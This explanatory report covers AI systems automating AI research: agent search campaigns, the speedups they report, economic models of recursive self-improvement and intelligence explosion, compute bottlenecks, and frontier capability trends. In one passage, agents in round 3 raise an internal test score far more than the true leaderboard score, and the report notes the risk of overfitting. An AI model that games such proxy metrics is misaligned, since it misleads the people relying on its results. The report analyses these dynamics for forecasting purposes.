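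In each round, eight agents worked on separate copies of this code. One ran it unchanged to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. A separate agent then summarised the results, and another rewrote the instructions for the next round. In an earlier design, specialised agents had passed unfinished work to one another like members of a research team. That design failed because it became impossible to tell which change had caused which result.

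| Round | Main approach | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Looking for gains that carry over | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score was one point below the best human entry and put the system eighth out of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026. In round 3, the internal score was misleading. The agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, where the model had seemed weakest, but this raised the internal score by nine points and the leaderboard score by only one. In the next round, the system stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that might lower it but raise the leaderboard score.

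Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had given it permanent instructions to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them, so it did not change strategy entirely on its own. The last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, is also small enough that luck might explain it. And since the system used the leaderboard to guide its search, it could have begun to overfit that score too. A fresh test not used in the search would settle this.

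The campaign also shows that a search can make fewer attempts when each trial takes more compute. Four rounds of eight agents allowed about 32 attempts, compared with Karpathy's 700 experiments. Shi and colleagues estimate that a trial on the larger model takes roughly a thousand times as much compute as one on the smaller model. They ran the campaign only once, on one model and one benchmark. They also applied the system to models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with, so that work shows only that the loop can run at those sizes.

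*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes agents that try to deal with misleading scores directly by revising the tools that diagnose problems in an RL run, as well as the training itself. On one software-engineering task, the result was 4.39 percentage points better than that of a human-designed training setup.

### A 52-fold speedup on a small task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

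The size of Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup. Developers have already optimised the code for their largest runs, where even a small inefficiency is very expensive, so that code has less room for improvement.

The chips also limit the possible speedup. If a large training run already uses 40% of the operations its chips could theoretically perform, rewriting the code without changing the arithmetic can make the run at most 2.5 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original code uses less than 2% of what the chips can do, or does a lot of unnecessary work.

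The comparison between models is more informative, because they all worked on the same task. In under a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled researcher given several hours to doing far better. If the remaining inefficiencies in frontier code are hard to find, Claude might still find some that people have missed. But there may be few left, so a better model could score much higher on this test and still save only a few percent on a frontier run.

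### Research without a score to improve

Making code faster is an unusually well-defined goal. In another project, Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and supplied the score:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

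The gap is the difference between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, these recoveries would mean scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. However, Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so a search can beat people by a wide margin on a small version of a problem without producing a method that a company can use.

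*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research without giving it a score to improve. The research questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether changes to a language model's parameters can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes unreliable on new data. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credit for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

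The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, fixed faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, after a few detectors failed, the agent claimed that no detector of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Other AI systems repeatedly criticised drafts of the papers and found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded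 by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent used better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. So the failures probably did not come only from one model or one set of tools.

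The study was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions using their own approach, which could have made them less receptive to a different one. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. They say that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published their reviews and most of their records so that others could check their judgements.

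Anthropic tested research judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asking Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be able to catch many mistakes but not to direct a project.

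How much this matters depends on where large gains in training come from. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. This argument supports steady progress more than a jump. The Transformer was a new design, but DeepMind found the Chinchilla correction by training many models and fitting curves to the results. Agents that can run experiments but lack research taste seem more likely to find a correction of that kind than to invent a new type of network.

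### What a self-discovered jump would take

The table converts each published speedup into the time it would take to make the same gain if effective compute grew fifteenfold a year. It treats each speedup as if it had applied to a whole frontier training run.

| What the AI system sped up | Reported gain | Progress if a frontier run gained as much |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Gemini | 1% less time | 1.4 days |
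| Training of a small language model (autoresearch) | 11% faster | 2 weeks |
| Training of a large model at Klarna | 2 times as fast | 3 months |
| Training of Schrödinger's force models | about 4 times as fast | 6 months |
| Anthropic's small training task | about 52 times as fast | 1.5 years |

Only the 1% gain came from a frontier training run. The others came from smaller or more specialised models, and the largest came from a test that Anthropic says does not measure real training efficiency. DiscoRL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training are not in the table because their results are test scores, which cannot be converted into savings in training compute.

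To put a model one year ahead of this trend, an AI system would need to find a fifteenfold gain that holds at frontier scale. That would take about 270 improvements the size of AlphaEvolve's, or 26 the size of Karpathy's, even if none of them overlapped. The trend already includes a threefold improvement in methods each year, so these gains would have to be in addition to those people would have found anyway.

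Whether small improvements produce a jump also depends on how quickly they are found. If an AI system found 270 of them over several years, developers would add them to one model after another, and progress would at most get faster. A jump would require one very large improvement or a great many small ones between two successive models. The benefit of a large improvement would probably have to grow with scale, as the Transformer's did, and a search that keeps only what helps in five-minute trials is badly suited to finding one like that.

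No published case comes close to a one-year jump in frontier training. AlphaEvolve, an AI system, has improved the training of a frontier model, and DiscoRL's automated search found a general learning rule better than those people had written, but no published result combines the two and produces a large gain. A company with such a result would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public record is weaker evidence about what developers have found privately.

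## When each improvement speeds up the next

AI systems have so far found mostly small improvements, but these can add up quickly if each one makes the next easier to find. A system that makes AI research 1% faster brings forward every later discovery, including some that will speed up research again. In this software feedback loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI on the same hardware. The loop can fade out or keep accelerating, depending on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

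### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

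Good's argument leaves out how hard each step is. Each new design could be much harder to improve than the one before, as with Yudkowsky's compiler, whose gains levelled off at 25%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of inputs such as data or compute.

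Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says it has not achieved this. By the broadest definition, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time already counts. These different definitions may partly explain why, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the start of Good's loop in the same research tools that others find mundane.

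### A model of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or an equally valuable smaller number of better ones.
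- R is research effort, the amount of research under way at a given time.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress.
- β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.
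- k is a constant that sets the starting pace.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1. This ratio is called the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

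Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with an example about research papers. Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, because the two AIs would then need the same two months.

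In the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 0.5 and measures time in units of the first doubling.

| Total gain in software | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 1,024-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| About a million-fold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| About a billion-fold | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
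| No limit | 14.9 | never | never |

With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would together take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. If the first doubling took six months, S would become infinite after seven and a half years. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

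The two cases look similar over the first few doublings. A 32-fold gain takes 4.4 units of time in one and 5.8 in the other, a difference that ordinary errors in measuring software progress could easily hide. Software could already have improved a thousandfold by the time the difference became obvious.

In practice, S can't become infinite. A fixed set of chips can do only so much useful work, so r must fall as software approaches that limit, and would reach zero there. Doubling times also can't keep shrinking if every improvement requires an experiment or training run that takes some minimum time. The accelerating case can therefore describe at most a limited period.

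How long the period lasts depends on how much room for improvement is left when AI takes over the research. Forethought sees no reason to think the limit is just above human ability, since humans were only the first species intelligent enough to do science. AI systems that can do this research will probably also have been trained with far more computation than a person's brain uses while they grow up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Neither argument is enough to estimate how much room is left.

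### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by looking at progress that people made. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates,

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Forethought collected estimates from several fields. Epoch AI produced most of them, and Forethought made the rough one for algorithms in general.

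| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI. Image recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated that r was between 0.8 and 2.4, so r could be above or below the threshold even in this field. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

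The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. It divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most of those programmers and graduates were not trying to invent better algorithms.

Forethought then adjusts the figures by judgement. Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as running a finished model faster, which might as much as double r. Measures of efficiency also miss new capabilities, and counting those could double r again. This gives a range for r of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the loop would have a fixed amount. The adjustments are as large as the differences they are meant to settle, and the final range includes both a loop that accelerates and one that fades.

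For language models, most of the uncertainty about r comes from how fast methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both methods and research effort grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year, which makes r 2.1 if effort still grows threefold. The ends of its range, twofold and fiftyfold, give 0.6 and 3.6.

A high r does not cause runaway growth by itself. The economist Tom Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for AI chips, although Forethought says these figures may be too high. Hardware progress still did not become runaway growth, because people did the research and their numbers did not double with each generation of chips.

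### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and the loop does not supply the compute to run them. If the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run far fewer experiments. Estimates of r based only on the number of researchers also attribute to researchers progress that extra compute made possible.

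How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is high, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. If σ is zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows what happens when labour grows but compute does not, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

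| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | almost 2 times | almost 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Below 1, effort hits a ceiling however many researchers there are, and the loop stalls. At exactly 1, the loop can still accelerate, but only if r is higher. If labour accounts for a share γ (gamma) of research effort, the condition becomes

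γ × r > 1

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, sets γ at 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in American data. At that value, r would have to exceed 1.4. AI research spends much more of its money on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With γ at one third, r would have to exceed 3.

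In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for frontier AI developers. They looked at how companies' mix of researchers and compute varied with the relative price of the two. If compute gets cheaper and companies barely change the mix, they probably cannot use one in place of the other.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted compute. When they counted all research compute equally, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so an explosion seemed possible. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed each year for experiments near the size of the largest models, their estimate of σ was close to zero. They had little data, especially on wages and research compute, and both later joined Cunningham in calling the findings inconclusive.

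The disagreement therefore turns largely on whether researchers need large experiments. Forethought gives several reasons why they might not:

- As training becomes more efficient, reaching a given level of ability takes less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to S, the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.
- Researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.
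- With abundant labour, AI systems could check every experiment for errors beforehand, choose the most informative ones and stop each as soon as the result is clear.
- Work on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model needs much less compute than pre-training does.

OpenAI's forecast is weaker support than it appears because it covered only how a chosen method would perform at a larger scale. An automated researcher would also have to predict which of many new methods will work best at that scale. Kaplan's team relied on small runs to make this kind of choice and got it wrong.

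Fixed compute could also make good ideas run out sooner. In the past, each increase in scale gave researchers new methods to try, and the easiest gains at each scale came first. With fixed hardware, researchers would not reach new scales. Estimates from Gundlach's team, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, give an idea of the effect. Pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For the same research effort, the slower pace would cut an estimate of r by more than half.

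Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until T also grows. They also give a reply. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. An AI system stuck with fixed compute would have a reason to look for methods that work well at its own scale, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

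Training time is a further obstacle, since a large pre-training run can last months. Forethought replies that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. A thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Doublings could then keep getting faster, but more slowly than the simple equation implies. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has also argued that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an explosion even after full automation.

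In practice, the number of chips would also grow. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, and that compute improves AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can push the combined feedback past the threshold even if the software loop alone falls short. The economic loop is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and wait for chips.

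### Whether today's loop is strong enough

The simple equation assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues replace this with a rough calculation for today's AI, in which people still direct the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

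strength = r × (ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency) × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point)

If the loop's strength is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, which the researchers call self-sustaining acceleration. They set r at 1 and the second number at 6.5, which they took from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. With those values, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

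Nobody has measured that gain directly. As a substitute, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude, in a survey for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the strength is

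1 × 6.5 × (ln 4 ÷ 16) = 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The result is sensitive to each input:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| The researchers' values | 0.56 |
| Staff became only twice as productive | 0.28 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 1.2 |
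| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 ECI points | 1.1 |

The true figure is probably lower than 0.56. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers speed up research by a smaller amount, because research also needs compute. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes but methods are improving no faster than it assumes, r is below 1.

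The main reason to expect a higher figure is that the gain per point has probably risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop could therefore have crossed the threshold recently, even if the average over 16 points is below it.

Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The figures above come from the September version of their paper, which first appeared in July 2026. METR's *Notes*, where they introduced the paper, listed no revision as of 22 November. Earlier that month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

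Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training uses two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency rises quickly at first, but progress stalls once the improved process costs almost nothing, because the other still costs as much as before and the total has only halved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of model training than others, particularly those where it can check results easily.

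A METR experiment shows a similar pattern in AI labour. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. An equation that treats AI and human researchers as interchangeable would miss this difference.

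Acceleration could also be limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then improve at AI research much faster than at the broader skills that matter to most of the economy, until some discovery improved those skills too.

### When a loop would count as a discontinuity

A feedback loop can produce a jump in calendar time without any break in the relationship between effort and results. Suppose AI takes over all the research, the first doubling of software takes a month, and r is 3. If λ is 1, as in Forethought's example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 80 days. If we count a doubling of software as a doubling of effective compute, this 1,024-fold gain equals 2.6 years of growth at the old rate of fifteenfold a year. A model built with the new software would be about 2.3 years ahead of the old trend.

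Every doubling of cumulative effort would still bring three doublings of software, and someone who followed progress daily would see a smooth curve getting steeper. But a government or competitor that saw only public models, released several months apart, would see a large jump from one model to the next.

A loop with r below 1 could also be fast for a while. With r at 0.7 and the same initial doubling time of one month, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before slowing down. Forethought compares this to today's overall rate of AI progress, except that hardware would no longer contribute and the systems could already do AI research on their own.

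These examples depend on a fast start, which requires a large rise in research effort. Forethought guesses that full automation could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. With λ at 0.6, reaching one month would take about 20 times the effort, and with λ at 0.4, about 88 times. The compute used to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so research effort could rise that much within weeks. Software would then start improving faster from its existing level. Research effort might also rise gradually. Early systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

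Automating the last research task that only people can do might also be a threshold. Until then, each project still has to wait for the human part, even if AI does its share 1,000 times as fast as people would.

| Share of the original research time that still needs people | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

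Going from 99% automation to 100% makes research 11 times as fast. If one new model automated all of that last 1%, research effort would jump, even though the model might score only slightly higher than its predecessor on a test of research skills.

Whether this happens suddenly depends on how people's share of the work shrinks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of work that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. If that holds, the share approaches zero without reaching it, and research speeds up smoothly. A jump would require several of the remaining tasks to depend on one ability that AI lacks, such as judging which results matter, so that a single model with that ability could take over all of them.

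Growth could also become explosive long before full automation if the tasks left to people slow the rest less. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which automating only 13% of tasks is enough. The model assumes that abundant AI work can make up for slow human work, the opposite of the table's assumption. The economists think bottlenecks matter in practice, but they also find that explosive growth can continue despite them if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

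## What the record of frontier models since 2024 shows

An exceptional training method or a threshold of scale should put a single model well above the trend of earlier models. A strong feedback loop should instead make the trend keep getting steeper. Developers have released enough models since 2023 for researchers to look for both patterns, although companies now leave some of their best models unreleased.

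### A steeper trend since 2024

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, up from 8. The table compares four leading models with a line that starts at GPT-4 and rises 8 points a year.

| Model | Date | ECI score | Old trend | Years ahead of old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
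| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 125.8 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 145.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 153.8 | 1.7 |

The lead over the old trend grew over several models, as it does after a change of slope. Even o1 was only about four months ahead on the index, which averages tasks that reward careful reasoning with many others that gained less. On the reasoning tasks, its new training may have put it one to two years ahead.

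Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several other measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out. That timing is consistent with the acceleration coming from a better training method, RL for reasoning. But few benchmarks cover enough models to make this comparison, and most of those that do test programming or mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

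The index shows no second break of that size. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best public score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI had already measured. If AI-assisted research has sped up progress since then, the effect on the best public models has so far been small.

### Time horizons

The other widely used measure is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly technical tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. Such a curve has the form

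chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14-hour tasks half the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Those two figures give a b of about 0.53. The curve then predicts 94% success on four-minute tasks and 26% on tasks of 100 hours.

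With a curve this shallow, a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6's horizon doubled, its success rate on 14-hour tasks would rise only from 50% to 59%. With 20 tasks of about that length, two more successes would be roughly enough to double the horizon.

Understanding AI lists horizons for several leading models, with a slightly lower figure for Opus 4.6. The last column shows how quickly the horizon doubled between each model and the next.

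| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR's own fits show a similar change. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

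Even an impressive new record may be unremarkable on the faster trend. Opus 4.6 doubled the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The faster trend has a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, so Opus 4.6 was about one month ahead of it.

In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The longest task took people about 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model completes most of the long tasks, researchers have too few failures to estimate its horizon, so they could miss a large jump by a stronger model.

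### A leap on one benchmark

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose far more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve all of the puzzles. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first two scores would have expected Astra to reach about 40%. By that standard, Astra was about three months ahead. But benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, which is flattest near 0% and 100%. To allow for that, the scores can be converted with

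ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

On this scale, the best score rose by 1.1 units a month from March to July and by 1.0 a month from July to September. The apparent leap therefore matched the earlier trend, although two earlier scores are weak evidence of a trend. The scores also come from different companies' models.

On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The first harness was ARC Prize's standard one, which treats all developers' models alike. The second used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software around the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did, and not from scale or further training.

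Astra's ECI score was close to the post-2024 trend. A large gain on one benchmark barely moves a broad index unless many other abilities improve too, but the gain can still matter a great deal if the improved ability is dangerous.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step change?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger candidate for a jump in general capability. It came out about two months after Opus 4.6 and was especially good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Todd estimated that its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, represented about six months of progress in those two months, which would put it four months ahead of trend.

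Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch AI's own scale, close to the trend, and Todd heard that even this might be slightly too high. Rising 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150, the trend would have reached 160 by April 2026, when Mythos came out.

Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agentic tasks. A commenter on his post pointed out that the two assessments used the same data. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. If Anthropic had previously been behind the industry's trend, Mythos could therefore have been near that trend but ahead of Anthropic's own.

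Todd favoured catching up as one of the explanations. He also thought Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it might be about five times as large. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, five times as much training compute equals about seven months of progress, more than enough to explain the gain. But price is only indirect evidence of size, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every two months.

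Todd considered two other explanations less likely. One was that models had begun to learn general planning and error correction, so those that succeeded at tasks lasting weeks would soon succeed at tasks lasting months. A commenter objected that junior programmers who can complete a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily run a project with a million lines of code. Longer projects may require different skills as well as more reliable ones.

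The last possibility was that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Todd used an estimate that Anthropic's models made its researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute. One formula that fits those two numbers is

overall speed = researchers' productivity^0.39

| Researchers' productivity | Overall speed of progress |
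|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.6 times |
| 17 times | 3 times |

By this formula, Anthropic would have needed a 17-fold rise in productivity to work three times as fast and make six months of progress in two. Its researchers reported only about a twofold rise with Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had released before Mythos. AI assistance probably contributed to Mythos, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

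### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used much better data to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews, according to passages from METR's November report quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not test the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

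AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new pace is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a discussion thread that re-examines METR's chart. That implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. After one year at the new pace, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend.

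The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR varied its assumption about the test tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose a new model solves a group of tasks that the previous one could not. The model gains about 5 points if the index rates those tasks as 5 points harder, and about 10 if it rates them as 10 points harder. Spacing the hardest tasks differently can therefore make steady progress look like an acceleration, or hide an acceleration.

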